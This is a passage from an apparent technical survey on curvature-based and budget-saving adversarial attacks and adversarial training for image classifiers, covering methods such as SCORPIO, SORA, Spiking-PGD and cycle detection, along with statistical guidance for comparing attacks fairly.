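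All the robust accuracies are measured against PGD, with no AutoAttack results to confirm them. This matters more than usual because training on a single-step attack can produce networks that are robust only to weak attacks.

### SCORPIO and the cost of a second gradient

SCORPIO, the training method in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, pays for a few more gradients. It builds a quadratic model of the loss around the clean image,

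Q(v) = g·v + ½ v·Hv,

and looks for the perturbation v within the limit that makes Q largest. It does this with the Frank-Wolfe method:

1. Start at the limit in the direction of the gradient g.
2. Compute the slope of the model, g + Hv, using a finite difference for Hv.
3. Find the allowed perturbation s that has the largest dot product with this slope. In L-infinity this is ε times the slope's signs, and in L2 it is the slope scaled to length ε.
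4. Replace v with (1 − γ)v + γs, where γ is 1 in the first round, 2/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds.

The method needs no projection, because a mixture of two allowed perturbations is also allowed. The only step size to tune is the finite-difference step. With a forward difference, N rounds take N + 1 back-propagations, because every round reuses the gradient at the clean image. A central difference takes 2N + 1.

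In practice, SCORPIO hardly relies on the quadratic model. If h is the finite-difference step, the slope in step 2 becomes

(1 − 1/h) g(x) + (1/h) g(x + hv).

At h = 1, the clean gradient has zero weight, leaving g(x + v), the true gradient at the current perturbation. The paper's best forward-difference settings for CIFAR-10 have h between 0.95 and 1.15. At h = 1.05, the clean gradient has a weight of 5%. Similarly, the training loss adds r times the rise in loss, L(x + v) − L(x), to the ordinary loss, so with r = 1 it equals the loss on the attacked image. The values of r for CIFAR-10 range from 0.999 to 1.15. SCORPIO with three rounds is therefore close to ordinary adversarial training with a four-gradient attack whose update rule differs from PGD's.

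It performs well for the amount of computation it needs. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack on the classification margin. The clean accuracies are for the networks trained for L-infinity robustness.

| Training | Back-propagations per training attack | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORPIO, forward difference | 4 | 82.7% | 48.7% | 66.8% |
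| SCORPIO, central difference | 7 | 83.3% | 47.2% | 66.2% |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 81.7% | 49.9% | 68.8% |

With four back-propagations, SCORPIO comes within 1.2 points of PGD-10 training in L-infinity and 2.0 points in L2. The central difference estimates curvature more accurately than the forward difference and takes three more back-propagations, but produces slightly less robust networks. The forward difference may therefore succeed because it supplies the true gradient, rather than because it estimates curvature accurately.

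The smallest version of SCORPIO uses one round, or two back-propagations. Under L2 PGD-100 attacks, a model trained with it classified 65.97% of images correctly, compared with 62.81% for PGD-3 training. However, h and r were tuned by hand for SCORPIO. A stricter comparison would use a two-gradient PGD attack with steps as long as the perturbation limit, since one round of SCORPIO is nearly the same attack.

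The paper says SCORPIO shortens training but reports pass counts, not training times. It doesn't use AutoAttack, which came out the same year. In Qian and colleagues' tests, a SCORPIO-trained network beat a PGD-trained one under PGD-20 but not under AutoAttack, so PGD probably overstates the SCORPIO-trained network's robustness.

A tester could also use the Frank-Wolfe search as an attack. In L2 tests, three rounds did slightly better than PGD-10 against networks trained for robustness, with four back-propagations instead of ten. Against standard networks they did much worse. The paper explains this by how smooth the loss is, and supports it with a bound on the gap between the loss at the best perturbation and at the model's choice:

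2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3,

where M is the largest third derivative. The first two terms are unnecessary. The model's choice maximises Q, so the true best perturbation can't have a higher Q, and any remaining gap comes from the errors of the quadratic approximation. The last term alone is therefore a valid bound, and it makes the paper's point more clearly: the model works if the curvature changes little within the limit.

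The attack might improve further with longer steps. When H has no negative eigenvalues, as in a linear piece of a ReLU network, Q is highest at one end of the line from v to s. Since Q is always at least as high at s as at v, moving all the way to s gives a value of Q at least as high as any mix of the two.

### Epsilon overfitting

Training with FGSM takes only one back-propagation per attack, but it often causes catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within an epoch or so while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had this pattern.

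To see what happens between the clean image and the FGSM example, *SORA* took a network in this state, trained with a limit of 8/255, and attacked it with FGSM at many values of ε. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to handle perturbations of about the size it saw in training, but at smaller sizes its loss rose and then fell again. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting. FGSM with a fixed ε steps over the region where the loss is high and lands where it is low, sometimes lower than at the clean image. Training on such examples distorts the loss further.

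PGD reaches the region because its steps are short enough to stop inside it. A single-step attack could also land there if its step were the right length, which curvature can help estimate.

### SORA's step size

SORA (Second-Order Adaptive) chooses the length of the FGSM step from the slopes at its two ends. Let p be the signs of the gradient g at the starting point. Under the quadratic approximation, a step of size α changes the loss by

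α g·p + ½ α² p·Hp.

The product g·p is ‖g‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. If the loss bends downwards along p, it is highest where the slope ‖g‖₁ + α p·Hp reaches zero. Let g′ be the gradient after the step. Then p·g′ is the slope there, and the ratio

ρ = p·g′/‖g‖₁

compares the slope at the end with the slope at the start. Extending the straight line through the two slopes to zero gives the best step size:

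α* = α/(1 − ρ).

For instance, if a step of 0.02 reduces the slope to 60% of its starting value, the slope should reach zero at 0.05. If ρ is 1 or more, the loss isn't bending downwards, and SORA takes the longest step it allows.

The second gradient, g′, needs no extra back-propagation. Training already runs a forward and backward pass on the attacked image to update the weights, and continuing that backward pass one more step, from the first layer to the pixels, gives g′. The attack and the weight update together take two forward-backward pairs, the same as FGSM training.

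But g′ is available only after the attack on that image is finished. SORA therefore keeps a moving average of ρ, in which each new batch has a weight of 5%, and uses it to set the step for the next batch. The average loses detail about individual images. The justification is that the weights change little between batches and that catastrophic overfitting affects the whole dataset at once.

The published algorithm also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and draws each pixel value's step at random between 0 and α*, with α* capped at 2ε. It then clips the pixels to their valid range but doesn't enforce the perturbation limit, so with a random start of up to ε, a pixel value can end up as far as 3ε from its original value.

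SORA shortens its steps as the loss becomes more curved, but the constant makes it shorten them less than the theory requires. The random steps average half of α*, so if the best step size is b, the measured 1 − ρ is about α*/(2b). Substituting this into 0.02/(1 − ρ) shows that α* settles at √(0.04b). When b is 0.01, α* settles at 0.02 and the random steps average 0.01, which equals b. When b falls to 0.0025, they average 0.005, which is twice b.

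The same gradients also give a warning signal called PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between g and g′. A step of size α along p adds αHp to the gradient, and only the part of Hp at right angles to g turns it. For small steps,

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½ α² ‖(Hp)⊥‖²/‖g‖²,

where (Hp)⊥ is that part. In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A trainer could use this to save the weights or change the attack before the network collapses.

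### SORA under AutoAttack

Unlike the two earlier training methods, SORA has published AutoAttack results. The table compares it with other single-step methods on PreActResNet-18 networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. PathMNIST contains small colour images of tissue in nine classes, and ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet. N-FGSM adds more random noise before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the result to the perturbation limit. AAER penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than their starting points.

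| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

Of the methods compared, only SORA avoids collapse on PathMNIST, and the ablation suggests that this is due to its curvature-based step size. Removing that step size lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draws lowered it by only 0.21 points. The exact figures warrant some caution, because accuracy on this dataset is about ten points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10.

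On CIFAR-10, the curvature estimate had almost no effect. With the settings above, α* stays at its cap unless ρ falls below about 0.68, which happened only in a few early batches. At the cap, SORA amounts to FGSM with a random start and random step sizes. Its accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.64%, against 48.73% for N-FGSM, a difference well within the spread between runs, and its clean accuracy was 0.85 points higher. Changing the constant from 0.01 to 0.05 made no clear difference. Raising the cap from 1.5ε to 2.5ε increased robust accuracy from 45.70% to 49.36% but reduced clean accuracy from 83.97% to 75.87%.

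The way the hyperparameters were tuned weakens the claim that one fixed set works everywhere. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 couldn't be used to find good values for the constant or the averaging rate, so the paper tuned both on PathMNIST, the dataset with SORA's largest lead. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 there reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 19.90%. The paper also searched for better settings for several competitors, but found none that worked on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. ImageNet-100 is a cleaner test because it wasn't used for tuning. SORA beat AAER there by 1.4 points under AutoAttack and 9.0 points on clean images.

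### What each method reuses

A method needs gradients at two or more points to estimate curvature, and how useful the estimate is depends on which gradients the method uses and when it gets them.

| Method | Gradients it reuses | Information it gets | Back-propagations per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACG | The same image's gradient from the previous step | Change in the gradient along the last move | 100 per run, as for APGD |
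| Gong's method | The clean image's gradient | None beyond the gradient's direction | 1 instead of 10 |
| SCORPIO, three rounds | The clean image's gradient, combined with a new one each round | Mostly the true gradient at the current perturbation | 4 instead of 10 |
| SORA | Gradients from the attack and weight update on earlier batches | One average slope ratio for all images | 1, as for FGSM training |

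ACG has the most specific information, a full vector for each image, but uses it over distances where a quadratic model is unreliable. SORA has only a single number, which gives no information about which direction to take. It still prevents the collapse on PathMNIST, because that failure comes mainly from the distance moved.

SORA's ratio could also be useful in testing, where the delay would disappear. After a PGD step along p, one dot product with the next gradient gives p·g′ for the same image. A ratio below zero would mean the step had passed a maximum along p. APGD first considers shortening its steps at its first checkpoint, step 22 of a 100-step run, whereas this ratio would be available for every image after the first step. *SORA* uses the ratio only for training, so whether it would save back-propagations in testing is an open question.

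## Comparing a cheap attack with a full attack

To find out whether an attack saves back-propagations, a tester should compare it with ordinary PGD using the same number of back-propagations, then run a full attack to see what both missed. Without the full attack, a model can seem much more robust than it is. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top, at an L2 limit of 0.25. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct classifications under ten-step PGD, but only 8.4% under 200 steps. Going from ten to 200 steps lowered the figure by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders.

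The ten-step attack still needed about 100 back-propagations per image, because it made five runs at each of two step sizes. The 200-step attack used about 2,000. Running time rose by a similar factor, from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. Both attacks targeted standard encoders, so the result may not carry over to adversarially trained networks.

### The procedure

1. Use the same network, test images, norm, perturbation limit, loss and number of restarts for both attacks.
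2. Count every gradient, including those for the starting point and any curvature estimate.
3. Run both attacks at several budgets, such as 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 back-propagations, and plot robust accuracy against the number used.
4. Tune the baseline's step size as carefully as the new attack's settings.
5. Run a full attack on the images that survive.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the first two steps matter. It compares 102 attack implementations and scores each from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that the implementation always matched the best result of any attack tested. On ImageNet, under the L-infinity norm, one library's version of APGD scored 97%, while the original code, which used a different default loss, scored 39.1%. On CIFAR-10, under the L1 norm, APGD scored 90.9% with one run but 26% in a library that made five, because the extra runs used up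 the fixed budget.

An attack's description is an unreliable guide to how many gradients it computes. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. Cinà and colleagues wrap the network in an object that counts every forward and backward pass and stops the attack when it reaches the limit. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, even if the attack moves on from it.

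On a plot of robust accuracy against back-propagations, the horizontal distance between the two attacks' curves is the number of back-propagations saved at a given robust accuracy. The vertical distance is the difference in attack strength at a given budget. Comparing the attacks at one budget is not enough because the curves can cross. ACG, for example, gains most of its advantage late in a 100-step run.

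The baseline should include at least one attack that shortens its steps as it runs, because none of the attacks that ranked first in Cinà and colleagues' tests used a fixed step size. But a fixed-step attack can also be stronger. Doldo and colleagues gave APGD five runs of 100 steps and fixed-step PGD one run of up to 500, and PGD left a lower robust accuracy on five of seven CIFAR networks, by 7 to 12 points on four of them. A gap this large between two attacks with the same loss is a reason to check the weaker attack's settings against published results before drawing conclusions about the method. A tester can tune both attacks on about 100 separate images, trying the same number of settings for each.

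The full attack can be run on a random sample of the images that survive the cheap attack. Suppose 480 of 1,000 images survive. AutoAttack would take up to 912,000 back-propagations on all 480, but at most 190,000 on a random 100. If it breaks four of the 100, the estimated robust accuracy falls from 48% to about 46%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If it breaks none, it would probably break fewer than 3% of the other survivors, so the cheap attack's figure of 48% is probably within 1.5 points of what AutoAttack would give if run on all 480.

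### What a gap of one or two points means

The standard error of a robust accuracy p, measured on n randomly chosen images, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. If two attacks left accuracy at 50% and 48% on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

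Attacks on the same images allow a much more precise comparison, because most images are easy for both or hard for both. Let a be the number of images that only the new attack breaks and b the number that only the baseline breaks. The gap is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is

√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n.

The table assumes that the attacks disagree on 3% of the images.

| Test images | Only the new attack breaks | Only the baseline breaks | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
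|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 1 point | 0.55 points | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 5 | 2 points | 0.54 points | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 1 point | 0.17 points | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 50 | 2 points | 0.17 points | 11.6 |

A gap of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to come from the choice of images. With 1,000 images, a one-point gap falls just short of this and a two-point gap is convincing, but the standard error depends on how often the attacks disagree. If the new attack alone broke 120 images and the baseline alone broke 100, the gap would still be two points, but its standard error would be 1.5 points. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

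With separate counts of 25 and 5, the new attack is stronger but doesn't replace the baseline, which finds five adversarial examples that the new attack misses. Running both would lower robust accuracy from 48% to 47.5%.

The standard error doesn't account for randomness in the attacks themselves, so a tester should repeat both attacks with several random seeds. It also applies to only one network, so even a gap of ten standard errors is weak evidence about the gap on another network.

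### Choosing which models to attack in full

A tester with many models may be able to run the full attack on only a few. Picking those with the highest or lowest robust accuracy under a short attack doesn't work well. Across Huang and colleagues' 42 encoders, the rank correlation between accuracy under ten steps and the later drop in accuracy was −0.006, so the short attack didn't help predict which encoders would drop most.

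They found a much better guide in the margin, the correct class's score minus that of its closest rival. Let L be the fall in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts for a step to the perturbation limit. Let F be the actual fall after that step, and P the largest fall that PGD achieves. The quantity

(P − F)/L,

which they call drift, is the extra damage PGD does beyond a single step. If the gradient predicts a fall of 4, the single step achieves 3 and PGD achieves 5, drift is 0.5. Median drift under the ten-step attack had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the drop in accuracy between ten and 200 steps. With room for 11 encoders in the long test, picking those with the highest drift found 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Picking by robust accuracy found five.

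Measuring drift takes at most one more back-propagation than the short attack. Drift is large mainly when PGD does better by turning away from the direction of the first gradient, which is also when a curvature estimate can help. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether curvature-based attacks help more on high-drift models.

### Five runs of nine back-propagations

Lee and Chandrakasan compared models with a cascade, a series of attacks in which each stage runs only on the images that survived the previous ones. Their cascade for PGD combines the Eigen start with the remedies for vanishing loss and for units that switch on and off:

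| Stage | Start | Class used in the loss | Backward pass | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Correct class | Ordinary | 9 |
| 2 | Eigen | Correct class | Ordinary | 7 |
| 3 | Random | Second most likely class | Ordinary | 9 |
| 4 | Eigen | Second most likely class | Ordinary | 7 |
| 5 | Eigen | Second most likely class | Smooth substitutes | 7 |

The Eigen start takes two back-propagations, so every stage uses nine. The baseline is five runs of nine-step PGD from random starts. Both attacks therefore use at most 45 back-propagations per image, and the cascade gets no advantage from extra computation.

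The two attacks lead to different conclusions about pruning, which removes a network's smallest weights to reduce the computation needed to run it. Lee and Chandrakasan took a large WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, removed a quarter of the remaining weights, trained for ten more epochs, and repeated this until 7.5% of the weights were left. With weight decay, robust accuracy rose by 3.5 points under plain PGD, which suggests that pruning made the network more robust, but by less than 0.4 points under the cascade. Without weight decay, robust accuracy fell by more than 25 points under plain PGD, which suggests the opposite, but by less than one point under the cascade.

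If the test used all 10,000 images, sampling error can't explain the apparent gain of 3.5 points. The baseline measured how hard the networks were to attack in nine steps. Lee and Chandrakasan suggest that the extra training epochs with weight decay acted like the increasing weight decay in their earlier example, which made PGD need more iterations. For the version without weight decay, they attribute most of the error to vanishing loss in the original network, which pruning reduced.

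Vanishing loss also exaggerated the benefit of wider networks. Under plain PGD with an L2 limit of 1, a small network led another that was one-sixteenth as wide by 10.14 points. After the remedies for vanishing loss and switching units, the lead was 0.41 points.

The same method gives a test of regularisation techniques on WideResNet-28 networks, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Plain PGD | Cascade | Share of survivors that the cascade removes |
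|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 91.65% | 0.02% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed weight decay | 93.64% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Growing weight decay | 91.52% | 1.85% | 0.63% | 66% |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34% | 7.50% | 2.25% | 70% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75% | 12.80% | 12.79% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 65.58% | 64.82% | 1.2% |

Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and the input-gradient penalty discourages a steep loss around the training images. The last column is more informative than the change in points. The cascade lowers accuracy by similar amounts with growing weight decay (1.22 points) and adversarial training (0.76 points), but it breaks two thirds of the images that seemed robust with growing weight decay and only about one in 90 with adversarial training. On the adversarially trained network, plain PGD was already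 nearly as strong as the cascade, although a longer attack might lower accuracy further.

None of these totals isolates the effect of curvature, because the cascade changes the start, the loss and the backward pass together. Using five different attacks may also find more adversarial examples than using five similar ones. A direct test of the Eigen start would keep all five stages but, in stages 2, 4 and 5, replace that start with a random one and two more PGD steps.

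### Comparison with verified bounds

A verifier can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that some images have no adversarial example within the limit. The true value lies between this bound and the upper bound from an attack. Lee and Chandrakasan used bounds from mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU unit's on or off state as a variable and searches over the combinations. The networks were trained to be provably robust, and the attacks used five runs, each with 50 back-propagations on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10.

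| Network and L-infinity limit | Verified lower bound | Plain PGD | With the remedies | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40% (exact) | 54.96% | 54.09% | 34% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 58% |

For the last network, the true robust accuracy must lie between 22.40% and 22.86%, so a stronger attack could lower the estimate by at most 0.46 points, a limit that a full attack alone can't guarantee.

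Curvature seems to have contributed little here. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute most of the original gap to switching units on MNIST and to vanishing loss on CIFAR-10. Verification is too slow for large networks, so this check is mainly useful for testing an attack on small ones.

### Stopping PGD when it repeats itself

Some methods save back-propagations without estimating curvature. Doldo and colleagues stop fixed-step L-infinity PGD as soon as it enters a cycle. Cycles often arise at the edge of the allowed range, where a step overshoots the best point on the boundary, the next overshoots it in the other direction, and the attack alternates between two points.

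The attack multiplies each perturbation by a fixed random vector and stores a hash, a short code computed from the result, so it can detect a repeat without storing every perturbation. It stops when a hash repeats. The table covers six of the 12 defended networks, with a cap of 1,000 steps. Dividing the published totals by the number of test images gives the average per image.

| Network and dataset | Robust accuracy | Back-propagations per test image, PGD | With cycle detection | Saving |
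|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.15% | 582 | 54 | 90.8% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem, ImageNet | 55.03% | 551 | 321 | 41.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 483 | 18 | 96.2% |
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 453 | 445 | 1.7% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 592 | 27 | 95.4% |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 621 | 337 | 45.7% |

Both versions give the same robust accuracy because they take the same steps until the attack starts repeating itself. The PGD totals show that the baseline stopped as soon as it fooled an image, so the savings don't come from comparing against a baseline that kept attacking images it had already fooled. In the worst case, cycle detection saves almost no back-propagations, but it doesn't weaken the attack.

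However, the result is only as good as PGD's. For all but one of the ImageNet networks, robust accuracy was within one point of RobustBench's figure, but the gap was up to three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. Using the saved steps for new random starts didn't help much. With a cap of 500 steps in total, restarting after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on the seven CIFAR networks.

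Cycle detection and curvature-based starts suit attacks of different lengths. PGD has rarely begun to repeat itself after five or ten steps, so cycle detection can't save much in a short attack, which is what the Eigen and BFGS starts are designed for. A tester could also combine the two by using an Eigen start for a long run of fixed-step L-infinity PGD. Cycle detection doesn't work with APGD or ACG, because their next step depends on earlier ones.

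### Reusing layer outputs

Spiking-PGD, the method of Hou and colleagues, keeps the number of steps but does less work in each. Successive steps change the image only slightly, so many layers receive nearly the same input as before. At each layer, the attack computes

‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖/‖aₜ‖,

where aₜ is the layer's input at step t. If this relative change is below a threshold, the attack reuses the layer's previous output. Otherwise it computes the layer again.

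Reusing a stored output would normally break the backward pass, because the software would have no record of a connection between that output and the current input and would return a gradient of zero. Hou and colleagues restore the connection by multiplying the gradient at the output by the transpose of the layer's weights, as an ordinary backward pass would. This keeps the gradient useful but limits the time saved, because the multiplication is most of a layer's backward work. If forward and backward passes take equally long, skipping every forward computation would save at most half the time.

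Spiking-PGD has been compared with PGD and two related attacks on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For the same amount of computation, the plots show lower accuracy under Spiking-PGD, especially when that amount is small. But computation is measured in operations, so the 50% point on the plots' axis isn't necessarily equivalent to ten steps of PGD.

In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the threshold either stays constant or falls over time, and λ controls how fast it falls.

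| Threshold | Share of operations | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD training) | 100% | 80.18% | 48.75% |
| Constant, 0.025 | 45.2% | 80.52% | 48.78% |
| Constant, 0.05 | 14.3% | 86.48% | 37.59% |
| Falling, λ = 1 | 28.4% | 85.25% | 43.66% |
| Falling, λ = 2 | 44.1% | 82.33% | 47.45% |
| Falling, λ = 3 | 55.7% | 81.09% | 48.88% |

Hou and colleagues' table shows that λ = 2 keeps nearly all the robustness of PGD training with 44.1% of the computation, although they write that it needs under 30%. The setting that stays under 30% loses 5.1 points of robust accuracy. If the 44.1% counts only forward work, the attack would still take about 72% of the original time.

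The threshold is also hard to set. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.035 should have reduced the share of operations, but the share rose from 32% to 52%. At 0.05, the share was exactly one seventh, as it would be if a seven-step attack computed only the first step in full and reused every layer afterwards. All seven steps would then follow the same gradient. The published rule makes this more likely because it compares each input with the one from the previous step. A layer whose input changes by slightly less than the threshold at each step never updates, however large the total change becomes. Comparing each input with the one at the last full computation would fix this.

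Spiking-PGD assumes that the network's response changes little between steps, and a curvature estimate is useful only if the gradient changes, but both conditions can hold at once. After ten steps on a normally trained network, the layers' inputs were changing by less than 10% per step, while the gradients at 16 of the 18 layers were still changing by 10% to 74%.

### Benchmarks with a fixed number of passes

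Cinà and colleagues allow each attack a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps of PGD. To score an attack, they plot robust accuracy against the perturbation limit ε and compare the area under the curve with that of a reference curve, which uses the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the reference curve reaches zero at ε = 2. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the reference area is 0.9 and the attack's area is 1.0, its score is (1.8 − 1.0)/(1.8 − 0.9), or 89%.

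First-order attacks lead these rankings. Under the L-infinity norm, targeted APGD came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with scores of 97.6% and 99.2%. But the benchmark uses default settings and a generous limit, so it doesn't show which attack is best when only ten back-propagations are allowed. A tester could find out by using the same counter with a lower limit.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build on this work by choosing combinations of attacks for a fixed total number of passes. Their algorithm repeatedly adds or extends whichever attack improves the score most per extra pass. They tested the combinations on 13 held-out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences. Under the L2 norm, a combination with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the defences. Under the L-infinity norm, their combinations matched or beat it on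 up to ten.

That clearly saves passes, but not necessarily back-propagations. If half of the 4,000 passes are backward, the combination uses 2,000 back-propagations, slightly more than AutoAttack's maximum of 1,900. Much of the saving in passes probably comes from leaving out Square Attack's forward passes. Scionis and colleagues also found that rankings of defences depend heavily on ε. When they varied it under the L2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. A saving measured at one ε may therefore not hold at another.

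Shortening AutoAttack is a simpler option. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and reports robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The shortened attack is good enough for many purposes, as long as its results aren't compared directly with the leaderboard's. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds that AutoAttack takes significantly longer than an attack called BETA on top RobustBench models without giving a better estimate. That comparison is in seconds, so it doesn't show how many back-propagations BETA saves.

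### Signs of a misleading comparison

Several features of a published comparison should make a reader cautious:

- **Cost in iterations or seconds.** Four iterations of SOAE can take hundreds of back-propagations. Running time depends on the code: in Cinà and colleagues' L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, APGD took 711.5 seconds for 755 backward passes, while one version of PGD took 281.8 seconds for 990.
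- **A baseline that keeps attacking images it has already fooled.** Stopping on success would save much of that computation without any new method.
- **Several changes at once.** If the new attack also has a different loss or more varied starts, the gain may not come from curvature.
- **Only networks that are hard for short attacks.** A large saving there may disappear on an adversarially trained network, where plain PGD already does nearly as well.

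A report should identify the network, test images, norm, ε, loss, step sizes and software version. For each attack, it should give the number of runs, start-up gradients, steps, gradients per step and forward passes, and the average number of back-propagations actually used. The results should include the images that only one attack breaks, the spread over random seeds and the outcome of the full attack.

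The main result can then be reported in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with at most 45 back-propagations each, robust accuracy was 50.0% under the attack with random starts and 48.0% under the attack with curvature-based starts. The curvature-based attack broke 25 images that the random-start attack missed, and missed 5 that the random-start attack broke. Robust accuracy was 47.5% under the two attacks combined, and adding AutoAttack lowered it to 46.1%."
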